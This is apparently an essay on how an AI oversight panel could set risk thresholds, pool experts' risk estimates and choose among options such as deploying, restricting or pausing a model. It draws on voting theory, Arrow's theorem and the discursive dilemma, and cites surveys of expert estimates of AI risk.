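The fixed ballots, which *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) calls phantom votes, are numbers that the panel writes into its rule before anyone submits a proposal. Suppose its charter adds four of them, all at zero. The median is now the seventh of 13 ballots. In order, the ballots are 0, 0, 0, 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁵, and so on, so the threshold falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵. The members still have no reason to exaggerate, because their proposals don't affect the fixed ballots and a member can still move the median only by switching to a proposal on the other side of it.

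This rule is equivalent to a supermajority requirement. With four fixed votes at zero, the panel adopts the highest threshold that at least seven members are willing to go up to. Two fixed votes are equivalent to requiring six members, which here leaves the threshold at 10⁻⁴ because six members proposed at least that much. Eight are equivalent to requiring unanimity, and the threshold drops to the most cautious proposal, 10⁻⁶. Ten would break Moulin's limit, which is needed because fixed votes could otherwise override the members. If a charter put ten fixed votes at 10⁻⁶, the threshold would be 10⁻⁶ even if all nine members wanted something else.

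A tilt of this kind needs a justification, as a supermajority does. The harm of a catastrophe is a poor justification, because members already allowed for it when they chose their numbers. A better one is that the panel will compare the threshold with a very uncertain estimate of risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends margins of safety for this reason, and suggests that developers and governments set thresholds through deliberation among many stakeholders. However, adding four fixed votes doesn't produce a consistent margin. The votes lowered the threshold tenfold here, but they would have had no effect if all nine members had proposed 10⁻⁴. A panel that wants a tenfold margin should divide the median of the members' proposals by ten.

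### The thresholds that developers and regulators use

Older industries set numerical limits on risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In United States aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour, or about 9 × 10⁻⁶ per year of continuous flight. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ as broadly acceptable. An AI catastrophe could kill far more people than a plane crash, so an overseer who thinks these limits are about right has good grounds to propose a threshold below the panel's median of 10⁻⁴.

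Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly use capability thresholds instead. These are levels of performance, such as a certain degree of skill at cyberattacks, that trigger specific safeguards. According to Ziosi and colleagues, these thresholds often leave out external factors such as who might want to misuse the model, and developers find it harder to justify and calibrate the safeguards because the thresholds are only a proxy for risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which defines its risk thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, with no probability in the definition.

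Many developers also assess marginal risk, which is how much risk a model adds to a baseline. The baseline may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline keeps moving, total risk can build up across the industry without anyone noticing. Risk can also build up under a fixed limit for each model. If ten deployed models each carried a separate yearly risk of 10⁻⁴, they would all comply with a limit of 10⁻⁴, but the chance of a catastrophe from at least one of them would be about 10⁻³ a year. The panel's charter therefore has to state whether the limit applies to one model or to all of a developer's models together.

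### Combining estimates of the risk

A threshold sets how much risk is acceptable. To apply it, the panel also needs an estimate of how much risk a particular model poses. The model's risk is a question of fact, so the panel should combine estimates using the method that will give the most accurate result.

Members can compare their median estimate with the threshold, but this gives the same verdict as a majority vote on whether the model exceeds it. Both ignore how far above or below the threshold each estimate lies. Linear and logarithmic pooling use that information. Linear pooling takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Either method can give some members more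 weight than others.

Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk that an AI model causes a catastrophe at 10⁻³ and another puts it at 10⁻⁶. With equal weights, the linear pool is about 5 × 10⁻⁴ and the logarithmic pool is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If the threshold is 10⁻⁴, the model fails under linear pooling but passes under logarithmic pooling.

Linear pooling gives the same total risk whether the panel pools the experts' totals or pools each cause separately and adds the results. Suppose the catastrophe could come from a cyberattack or a biological weapon, but not both. The first expert attributes 99 per cent of her risk to cyberattacks, and the second attributes 99 per cent of his to biological weapons. If the panel pools each cause separately, the linear total is still 5 × 10⁻⁴, but the logarithmic total is about 6.3 × 10⁻⁶, a fifth of what it was before the split. With logarithmic pooling, someone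 could therefore lower the official estimate just by asking for a more detailed breakdown.

The logarithmic pool gives the same result whether the panel combines the experts' estimates before or after revising them for shared evidence. Suppose a new test goes badly, and both experts agree that this result is 1,000 times as likely if the model would cause a catastrophe as if it would not. The linear pool gives 25 per cent if the experts revise their estimates before the panel combines them, and 33 per cent if the panel combines them first. The logarithmic pool gives 3 per cent either way. In general, no method that gives both experts some weight has both this advantage and the linear pool's, so the panel should decide which it needs. The linear pool is more useful to a panel that adds up risks from many causes, and it errs on the side of caution when only one expert is alarmed.

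Both pooling methods can give a result too close to the members' starting estimate. Suppose two members start from a shared estimate of 10⁻⁴, and each finds a separate warning sign that multiplies the odds by ten, so each now estimates about 10⁻³. Someone who knew of both signs would estimate about 10⁻², but both methods give 10⁻³, as does the median. To combine their evidence and not just their conclusions, the members have to tell each other what they found.

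### Structured elicitation and past accuracy

Researchers have developed procedures for doing this with less of the conformity that worried Elster. The best known is the Delphi method. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Each expert gives an estimate, sees what the others said without learning who said it, and estimates again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). The experts first study the risk model and estimate alone. The organisers then lead a discussion of the largest disagreements, collect a second set of estimates and combine those. The experts do not have to change their estimates or reach consensus.

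These procedures also expose mistakes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a Delphi exercise on AI-assisted ransomware in which one expert seems to have ignored the baseline figure and gave a number three times lower. Another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks. The experts also differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed one.

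The risk analyst Roger Cooke devised a way to weight experts by their measured accuracy instead of their reputation. Each expert answers test questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. They give their answers as ranges. Experts whose ranges contain the truth about as often as they should, and are narrow enough to be useful, get more weight, and those who do badly enough get none. The method is justified if there are many test questions and they require the same skill as the real one.

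That second condition is hard to meet for AI catastrophes. The organisers can test how well someone predicts next year's cyber incidents, but nobody knows how far that skill carries over to events without precedent. The choice of weights can matter a great deal. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, and 89 experts. According to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the superforecasters put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while specialists in the field put it at 3 per cent. For 2030, the figures were 0.0001 and 0.02 per cent, a 200-fold difference. Weighting by forecasting record would therefore produce a lower estimate than weighting by knowledge of AI. Forecasting records can't be used to weight proposals for the threshold itself, because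 no one has a record of being right about how much risk is acceptable.

A panel may also struggle to find suitable experts. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that meaningful estimates require people who know both AI development and the relevant field, such as virology, and that such people are very rare. They discussed using language models to simulate experts in the same structured process that human experts follow.

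### How far experts' estimates differ

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is three times the median because some respondents gave very high numbers. The group repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent at 25 per cent or more.

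*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) points out that answers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Logarithmic pooling can't handle such answers, because a single zero forces the result to zero unless another answer is 100, in which case the result is undefined. The same paper reports answers to the question from 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median was also 10 per cent, but the middle 90 per cent of their answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. That narrow range is weak evidence of accuracy, since the models probably learned from much of the same text, perhaps including reports of these surveys.

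These figures cover all future AI and no set period, so a panel could not compare them directly with a yearly threshold for one model. If the risk were 10 per cent over 75 years, and the same each year, it would be about 1.4 × 10⁻³ a year for all AI systems combined.

Part of the spread comes from different assumptions about how fast AI will progress. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to cause, by 2030, a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability at 0.08 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 1 per cent if it progresses rapidly. Two experts who agree about the danger of a given technology may thus give very different overall estimates because they expect AI to progress at different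 speeds.

The definition of a catastrophe matters at least as much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, 2026) describes a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts. According to *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a post about the study, the experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. These estimates are far higher than the institute's, but the study counted any financial loss of over 100 billion dollars as catastrophic. The nine overseers need to agree on a definition before they submit any numbers, or they will be averaging answers to different questions.

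Single estimates also hide how unsure each person is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and half to each expert's own uncertainty. A panel that asked its members for ranges would see both the disagreement and the uncertainty.

### A well-informed minority

The main objection to the median is that it ignores a minority who know something the others don't. Suppose seven members estimate a model's yearly risk at 10⁻⁵, and two who have seen a report of a flaw in its safeguards estimate it at 10⁻². The median is 10⁻⁵, well under the threshold, and would be the same if the two had put the risk at 1. Linear pooling would give 2.2 × 10⁻³ and stop the release. The median protects against exaggerated alarms by limiting the influence of all extreme estimates, including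 justified ones.

The usual reply is that members should share their evidence before they submit numbers. If the two produce the report and it persuades at least three of the others to raise their estimates above 10⁻⁴, the median will also exceed the threshold. This can work when people disagree because some of them lack information, and there is some evidence that they do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

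Sharing evidence does not always lead people to agree, though. The organisers of the 2022 tournament had superforecasters and experts talk to each other, and offered prizes for accuracy, in the hope that their views would converge, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they did not. The two overseers may also be unable to share the report, if it is secret or a developer showed it to them in confidence. In either case, the other seven members' estimates determine the median. A panel that uses the median to combine estimates would do well to look at the whole spread first, and to find out why two members put the risk a thousand times higher than their colleagues did.

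The objection is weaker against a median of thresholds. If a member proposes 10⁻⁶ because she knows more than the others about how bad a catastrophe would be, she should tell them. But if she just accepts less risk than they do, she has no evidence that the median could miss. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly she feels, but a rule that did would reward members for overstating their feelings.

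## Choosing among three or more options, and voting on reasons

An agreed threshold rules out options that carry too much risk, but it may leave more than one. The nine overseers could deploy the model, pause, or restrict it, for instance by releasing it to 200 vetted users and monitoring what they do with it. Each overseer has a ranking of these three options. Voting rules that all work as a simple majority vote when there are two options can pick different winners from the same rankings when there are three.

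### Three winners from one set of rankings

Suppose the members rank the options as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | deploy | restrict | pause |
| 3 | pause | restrict | deploy |
| 2 | restrict | pause | deploy |

On the simplest ballot, each member ticks one option, and the option with the most ticks wins. Under this rule, called plurality, deploy wins with four votes, against three for pause and two for restrict. Yet five of the nine members rank deploy last, so it would lose a head-to-head vote against either of the others by 5 to 4. Restrict would also beat pause by 6 to 3, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. It comes last under plurality because few members rank it first, although nobody ranks it last.

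A run-off adds a second vote between the two options with the most first choices. Restrict drops out, its two supporters switch to pause, and pause beats deploy 5 to 4. The run-off avoids deploy, which a majority ranks last, but it also eliminates restrict, which six members prefer to pause.

The Borda count uses each member's whole ranking. With three options, a first choice earns two points, a second choice one and a third choice none. Restrict gets 11 points, and deploy and pause get 8 each. From the same rankings, plurality voting selects deploy, the run-off selects pause and the Borda count selects restrict.

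Under approval voting, members approve every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most approvals wins. The members' rankings alone don't determine the winner, because two members with the same ranking may approve different numbers of options. If the four who want to deploy also approve restriction, and the others approve only their first choice, restrict wins with six approvals. If the two who want restriction also approve a pause, and everyone else approves only their first choice, pause wins with five. If all nine approve only their first choice, deploy wins with four, as it does under plurality.

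A charter could define approval by telling members to tick every option whose risk they judge to be below the agreed threshold. But everyone would then tick "pause", so it would always win. This kind of approval voting is better suited to ruling out unsafe options, after which the panel can rank the rest.

The panel has a good reason to make the Condorcet winner its final choice when there is one. Here that is restriction. If the panel picks anything else, a majority would have preferred restriction and can fairly ask why the panel didn't choose it. Restriction is also the only kind of release that would pass here if the charter made a pause the default and required six votes to override it.

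### When every option loses a vote

There may be no Condorcet winner, however. Suppose the members hold these rankings instead.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | deploy | restrict | pause |
| 3 | restrict | pause | deploy |
| 3 | pause | deploy | restrict |

The last three members might hold the unusual but coherent view that a restricted release gives 200 chosen customers power over everyone else, and that the panel should therefore offer the model to everyone or to no one.

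Now deploy beats restrict, restrict beats pause, and pause beats deploy, each by 6 to 3. Condorcet discovered cycles of this kind too. Whichever option the panel chooses, six members would prefer the same alternative. Plurality and the Borda count both give a three-way tie.

If the panel votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) counts this among the main problems with majority rule, because whoever sets the agenda can exploit it.

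| First vote | Final vote, if members are sincere | Result | Result if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| deploy or restrict | deploy or pause | pause | restrict |
| restrict or pause | restrict or deploy | deploy | pause |
| pause or deploy | pause or restrict | restrict | deploy |

When everyone votes sincerely, the option that enters last wins. Looking ahead can change this result, as in the first row, where the three members who like deploy best can see that it would win the first vote and then lose to pause, which they like least. They therefore vote for restrict in the first round, and it goes on to beat pause. The result still depends on the order of the votes, so a chair who knows how the members will behave can choose an order that produces any of the three outcomes.

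The panel can take this power away by having each member rank all the options and working out all three head-to-head results from those rankings. The cycle remains, but everyone can see it. Under sequential voting, the panel would announce a 6-to-3 decision to pause and might never learn that restriction would have beaten pausing by the same margin.

Cycles are probably uncommon. If each of nine members were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three options, about 8 per cent of panels would have no Condorcet winner. Real people's rankings are less random, and List cites several studies that find cycles are rare. He also reports that, for many small departures from perfect randomness, the probability of a cycle falls towards zero as the number of voters grows, but this gives little assurance for a panel as small as nine.

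### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn the members' rankings into a ranking for the group. He proved that no such rule can always avoid this trouble and also meet certain conditions for being a better rule. List's statement of the theorem has five conditions.

- Universal domain, as in May's theorem, but for rankings instead of votes.
- Collective rationality: the result is a proper ranking, with no cycles.
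- The Pareto principle: if every member prefers one option to another, the group's ranking puts it higher too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of any two options depends only on how the members order those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no fixed member whose preferences always determine the result.

Leaving ties aside, a simple majority meets all five conditions when there are two options, but no rule meets them all when there are three or more. Head-to-head majority voting fails collective rationality, as the cycle shows. The Borda count never produces a cycle, but it fails independence.

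Because of that failure, someone can change the result by adding an option. Restrict won the Borda count in the first set of rankings, but the developer could then propose a fourth option, deploying the model and keeping the test results secret. All nine members think this worse than an ordinary deployment, though the four who favour deployment still prefer it to restriction. With four options, the points are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so deploy now gets 17 points, restrict 16, pause 13 and secret deployment 8. The developer has turned a restricted release into a full one by adding an option that no member ranked first, and no member has changed her mind about the original three. Restrict would still have beaten every other option in head-to-head votes.

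No rule based on rankings can meet all of the theorem's conditions, so a panel has to decide which one to give up. It can hardly give up the Pareto principle or accept a dictator. If it gives up independence, it must control who can add options. It also invites strategic voting, though that problem is hard to avoid altogether. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when three or more options can win, every non-dictatorial rule that always picks a single winner sometimes rewards a false ballot. List concludes that no aggregation rule is best everywhere. He also mentions that a panel can avoid the theorem by collecting more than rankings, such as ratings of how good each option is. Approval voting collects a little of this extra information, but its result depends on where members draw the line between options they approve and options they don't.

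### A method for breaking a cycle

Several methods choose the Condorcet winner when there is one and still produce a result when there isn't. The economist Nicolaus Tideman devised one of them, ranked pairs. Suppose one of the three members who ranked pause first and restrict last changes her ranking to deploy, restrict, pause. The cycle remains, but its three majorities now differ in size. The panel would then proceed as follows.

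1. Work out every head-to-head result. Restrict beats pause 7 to 2, deploy beats restrict 6 to 3, and pause beats deploy 5 to 4.
2. Put the results in order, largest majority first.
3. Accept the largest, so restrict ranks above pause.
4. Accept the next, so deploy ranks above restrict. This doesn't conflict with the first result.
5. Discard the last. Pause cannot rank above deploy if deploy is above restrict and restrict is above pause.

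The final ranking is deploy, restrict, pause, so the model is released to everyone. The method overrides the smallest majority it can. Deploying overrides five members who agreed on an alternative, while any other choice would have overridden six or seven.

An oversight panel, though, may be wrong to override those five, because they prefer a pause to a full deployment. Ranked pairs, like simple majority, is neutral between the options. If the loss ratio is high, a better charter might let the panel adopt an option only if it beats pause by a set margin. Here, restrict would pass that test comfortably, and deploy would fail it.

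Ranked pairs also can't resolve the original cycle, in which all three majorities were 6 to 3. The three options are in symmetrical positions, so no rule that treats all members alike and all options alike can choose among them. The charter has to break the tie with a default or by lot.

### Whether discussion prevents cycles

Some theorists of deliberation think that a panel that deliberates well will seldom need such methods. Miller argued in *Deliberative democracy and social choice* (1992) that discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked, and John Dryzek and Christian List developed the idea in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003). Single-peaked preferences rule out cycles when the number of voters is odd. In the panel's first set of rankings, everyone's preferences are single-peaked along a line from pause through restrict to deploy, and the Condorcet winner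 is the median member's favourite. In the second set, three members rank the middle option last, so their preferences are not single-peaked along that line.

List describes how discussion could remove such exceptions in three steps. The members first agree on what the choice is about, such as how many people should be able to use the model. They then agree on where each option lies on that scale. Finally, each member settles on a favourite point, with single-peaked preferences around it. Theorists call this a meta-agreement, meaning that the members agree on what they are disagreeing about, even if they don't agree on the best option.

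List, Luskin and colleagues tested the idea with deliberative polls. In these polls, organisers interview a random sample of the public, send the participants balanced briefing papers and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small moderated groups, question experts and policy makers, and then answer the same questions again. The study covered nine polls with between 132 and 343 participants each. They ranked options on 13 issues, from electricity supply in Texas to the future of the British monarchy. Before and after each weekend, the researchers worked out the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along the same line. (For the panel's cycle that share is two thirds, the lowest possible with three options and no ties.)

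The share rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose by 13 points on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, and fell slightly on the three that had received a lot. The largest rise, from 52 to 80 per cent, was on how towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue, where the options form an obvious line from full local control to compulsory sharing. Agreement on the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues, so the participants had not simply come to agree. On the issues where the researchers could measure knowledge, the share rose by 15 points among people who knew more by the end and by 5 points among those who knew less.

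These results support the claim that discussion gives preferences more structure. They offer much less support for the claim that it removes cycles, because all 13 issues had a Condorcet winner before the discussion as well as after it, so there was never a cycle that kept any option from beating all the others. The weekends did affect which option won, since the winner changed on eight issues.

It is also unclear which of the results would carry over to nine overseers. They may resemble the people ranking well-known issues, because they have argued about AI releases for years and have settled views. They may also resemble the well-informed participants, whose preferences became more structured even on the three well-known issues. The share rose by 8 points among those participants and fell by 11 among the less informed. The second comparison is more encouraging for a panel, but both rest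 on only three issues.

Discussion might even create cycles. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) simulated deliberation among participants who could be indifferent between options. The participants' preferences usually moved closer to a form of single-peakedness that allows ties at the top. But when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create inconsistent group preferences instead of eliminating them. The simulation depends on assumptions about how people revise their rankings, so we can't infer from it how often this happens on real panels. It does show that a cycle after two days of discussion doesn't necessarily mean the members talked too little.

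Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, object that agreeing on the line may be harder than agreeing on the decision. The nine would have to accept the same pair of opposed values, such as safety and access, mean the same things by those words, and agree on the facts that place each option between the two. Overseers often disagree about those facts. One member may think a restricted release is nearly as safe as a pause, while another expects someone to steal the model within a month and thinks the release is nearly as dangerous as full deployment.

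People can also agree on a decision without agreeing on what it is about. All nine might accept restriction, some to gather data, some to limit misuse and some to help hospitals sooner. Ottonelli and Porello also worry about members who see the choice differently. If the panel insists that the question is how many people get access, the three who rank restriction last look irrational, even though they are concerned about who would have power over whom.

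This objection is a good reason not to treat meta-agreement as an easy substitute for consensus. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a panel can avoid cycles, because that doesn't require full agreement on the line. If two of those three members came to prefer restriction to full deployment, while still liking a pause best, restrict would beat deploy 5 to 4 and pause 6 to 3, even if the third kept her ranking. The panel should hear her reasons before trying to change her mind, because a restricted release may concentrate power in a way her colleagues have overlooked.

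### Voting on the conclusion or on the reasons

Even when the only options are deploying and pausing, the result can depend on what the members vote on. Suppose the charter allows deployment if and only if the safeguards against misuse work and the developer has properly tested containment, the measures that keep the model from acting outside its intended environment. The members judge the two conditions as follows.

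| Members | Do the safeguards work? | Was containment tested? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 6 to 3 | yes, 6 to 3 | no, 6 to 3 |

Every member reasons correctly, but the majority positions are inconsistent. Majorities hold that the model meets each requirement, that a model meeting both may be released, and that this one may not be. Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls it the discursive dilemma, and he and List analysed it formally in 2002.

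In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit (2001) gives the example of workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if, and only if, the danger is serious and the protection effective. A majority thinks the danger serious and a different majority thinks the protection effective, but only a minority believes both. The workers keep the pay rise if they vote on it directly by private ballot, but give it up if the chair takes a show of hands on each question and the two results determine the decision.

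The private ballot, a conclusion-based procedure, leads the panel to pause the model, while the show of hands, a premise-based procedure, leads it to deploy the model. According to Pettit, a group that votes on conclusions follows its members' views about what to do but may be unable to give consistent reasons, whereas a group that votes on premises has consistent reasons but may do something that most of its members oppose. Drawing on republican political theory, he prefers that the group have consistent reasons where it can.

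Changing the requirements doesn't help much. Carr (2009), in *Deliberation versus Outcome*, imagines a college committee that awards a prize for meeting three criteria. He shows that the inconsistency survives with two criteria or more than three, and also if a candidate has to meet only one. Requiring every vote to be unanimous prevents it, but then the committee will often reach no verdict.

High quotas short of unanimity can work if there are few requirements. If seven of the nine members accept each of two requirements, at most four have doubts about one or both, so at least five accept both. With three or four requirements, the quota needed to guarantee a majority for the conclusion rises to eight, and with five or more it rises to nine.

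### Which procedure suits a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It typically consists of many claims that must all hold, so overseers who vote on safety cases will often face this problem. If all the claims must hold and every vote uses the same quota, voting on each claim separately is never stricter than voting on the conclusion, because anyone who accepts the conclusion also accepts every claim.

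Voting on the premises can still be more accurate than voting on the conclusion. Suppose that 80 per cent of models meet both of the panel's requirements and the rest fail exactly one, and that members judge independently and are right 70 per cent of the time on each requirement. Each member then has only a 49 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7) of recognising that a good model meets both, so a majority vote on the conclusion holds back more than half of the good models. The last column in the table assumes a loss ratio of 20.

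| Procedure | Good models released | Bad models released | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion, five votes | 48% | 2.4% | 0.52 |
| Premises, five votes each | 81% | 8.9% | 0.51 |
| Premises, six votes each | 53% | 1.8% | 0.45 |

Voting on premises with a quota of six releases more good models and fewer bad ones than voting on the conclusion. It would also release the model in the example, which passed on each point by 6 to 3. On these assumptions that is the right decision, even though six members oppose release. Each of the six doubted the model on only one point, and six colleagues judged that it passed on that point. If the two kinds of failure are equally common, the odds that the model meets both requirements rise from 4 to 1 before the vote to 51 to 1 after it.

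This argument treats the doubts as random mistakes by equally good judges. Suppose instead that the safety case has nine requirements and that each of the nine panel members is the specialist on a different one. Each finds a flaw in her own area and trusts the developer on the rest. Every requirement then passes by 8 to 1, with its specialist outvoted, so the premise-based procedure releases a model that every member believes should stay in the laboratory. Carr considers giving more weight to members with expertise on the point at issue. A premise-based panel of specialists would need to do that or let each member block a claim in her own field.

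List notes that people may disagree about which propositions count as premises, and that this gives whoever sets the agenda some power over the result. A developer who writes the safety case could replace a doubtful claim that the safeguards work with three narrower ones: that the safeguards block known attacks, that monitoring detects new ones, and that staff respond in time. Six of nine members might doubt that the safeguards work overall, with a different two doubting each narrower claim. The broad claim would fail by 6 to 3, but each narrower claim would pass by 7 to 2.

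Members can also exploit the procedure. In the original example, three members accept the safeguards but oppose release because of containment. If two of them also vote against the safeguards, that requirement fails by 5 to 4 and they get the pause they want. The panel would then publish a finding that the safeguards don't work, even though most of its members think they do, and the developer might spend months fixing the wrong thing.

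Voting on premises therefore suits a safety case when the charter has fixed a short, complete list of requirements in advance, most members can judge each requirement, and the panel has to publish reasons that later panels will follow. Voting on the conclusion is better when the case has many parts, when each member understands only some of them, or when the decision depends on an overall judgement that nobody has broken down into parts. It is also better when members accept a release but will never agree on the reasons, as might happen with a restricted release.

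A panel can use both, by voting on each premise and then on the conclusion, as long as its charter specifies what to do when the results conflict. Pettit points out that the group doesn't have to accept the conclusion its premises imply. It can keep the conclusion it voted for and revise one of the premises instead. If the nine still have time before Friday, the six who oppose release should first explain their doubts to the colleagues who don't share them. Three of them think the safeguards fail, and three think nobody tested containment properly. The panel can check at least the second claim in the developer's records.

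## Deadlines, and what applies when no option has enough votes

Checking the developer's records will take the nine overseers some time, and they have only until Friday. Their charter needs a stopping rule, which sets when they must end the discussion and vote. Elster's point that time runs out before people agree explains why they need a vote, but not when to hold it. The charter also needs a default for when no option reaches its quota.

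### Four ways to end a discussion

The panel could set a fixed deadline, such as noon on Friday. This prevents anyone from cutting the discussion short or dragging it out, but the discussion ends even if members are still learning, and nobody has time to check a claim first made at 11:55. The charter must also specify what happens at noon. If the proposal lapses, members who prefer the default can win by talking until the deadline, but a mandatory vote prevents this.

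Alternatively, the members could vote on when to close the debate. If closing it takes six votes and approving a release takes five, the four doubters can prevent the other five from ever voting on the release. *Cloturing Deliberation* (Anesi and Safronov, 2020) gives the example of the United States Senate, where ending debate takes three fifths of all senators, so a minority can block bills that have majority support. But if five votes can close the debate at any time, the five could cut the four off after ten minutes. The charter can avoid both problems by guaranteeing a minimum time for discussion and then letting members close it with no more votes than the decision requires.

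Whether members would vote to continue depends partly on what they disagree about. *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions* (2026) argues from theory and experiments that people are more willing to vote for further information, relative to what they would pay for it on their own, when the group disagrees more before receiving it and less afterwards. The nine might therefore agree to another week of tests if they are split over whether the safeguards work, but they are less likely to do so if they are split over how much risk to accept, because the tests would leave them just as divided.

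A chair could also decide when to stop. *Stopping rules for majority voting* (Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues, 2018) compared this with a time limit and a vote to adjourn, using 49 groups of five people. Each person had a favourite point on a map and earned more money the closer the group's final choice was to it. In each round the computer picked a member at random to propose a point, and the group decided by majority whether to move there. Members could not talk to each other. Some groups stopped after 15 minutes, others when a majority voted to adjourn, and the rest when one member, in effect the chair, chose to end the session. The researchers gave this power to the member whose favourite point was furthest from the centre of the group. The table shows averages for the 25 groups in which one point, the majority's choice, would have beaten every other in a head-to-head vote.

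| Who or what ended the session | Rounds | Minutes | Distance from the majority's choice | Distance from the chair's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.8 | 9.9 | 7.7 | 134.9 |
| Time limit | 11.7 | 16.3 | 22.6 | 131.7 |
| Chair | 32 | 22.1 | 52.7 | 80.0 |

Chairs got results much closer to what they wanted, but those who held out for more rounds did no better than those who stopped early. Across the whole experiment, 16 groups had a chair, and the researchers had to stop four of those groups because their chairs would not.

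In 16 of the 17 groups with a time limit, the results were much the same as with the vote to adjourn. In the other group, the first member to propose waited until the 15 minutes had almost run out and then proposed his own favourite point, leaving no time for a counter-offer. Three of the other four members would have earned more by accepting, but the group voted the proposal down, and one member called the vote "spite". Game theory predicts that everyone in this position will wait until the last minute, but nobody in the other 16 groups tried it. Panel members who can talk to each other might plan a last-minute proposal more carefully, or might shame each other out of making one.

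Finally, the panel could stop when members no longer change their positions. It might hold a secret poll every half-day and close the discussion once two polls in a row give the same result. This avoids wasting time on arguments that no longer persuade anyone, but an unchanged total of five to four can hide the fact that two members have swapped sides. Positions may also have settled only because the evidence that would change members' minds is due next week. A member who wants to delay the decision could change his answer in every poll. This test is therefore better suited to closing the discussion early than to extending it past a deadline.

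### Whether agreement is a good reason to stop

Landemore and Page (2015), in *Deliberation and disagreement*, argue that whether a group should keep talking until it agrees depends on the task. When the group is solving a problem, such as how to design a safer release, consensus is an ideal outcome. When it is predicting something, consensus is generally a poor stopping rule and probably not even desirable. They recommend ending discussion of a prediction in what they call positive dissensus, disagreement that leads to a more accurate combined forecast.

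An example in Landemore's earlier paper shows how disagreement can help. Three voters predict whether each of 16 types of presidential candidate would be competent in office. One looks only at social policy and is right about 10 types. Another looks only at fiscal policy and is right about 14. The third considers both and is also right about 14. No two voters are wrong about the same type, so a majority vote is right about all 16. If discussion had persuaded all three to adopt the fiscal voter's method, they would have agreed every time but been right about only 14.

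Landemore chose the numbers to produce this result, and three people who are wrong in the same places would gain nothing by disagreeing. The example still shows what a group can lose by talking until everyone thinks alike, which is the same loss that made nine votes based on shared evidence worth so little.

Most safety questions involve both solving problems and making predictions. When the nine ask how someone might misuse the model, or which restrictions would stop them, they are solving a problem. If one member suggests a better restriction, the others can often see that it is better, so it makes sense to keep talking until nobody can improve the plan. Asking how likely someone is to get around the restrictions within a year calls for a prediction, so they should share what they know, write down separate estimates and combine them without trying to agree.

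Consensus is less reliable for some of the panel's problem-solving than Landemore and Page's distinction suggests. The members can recognise a good restriction, but they can't tell whether their list of dangers is complete. If all nine have missed the same danger, they may all agree that the list is complete. Before closing that part of the discussion, the panel could ask someone who did not attend it to look for dangers they missed.

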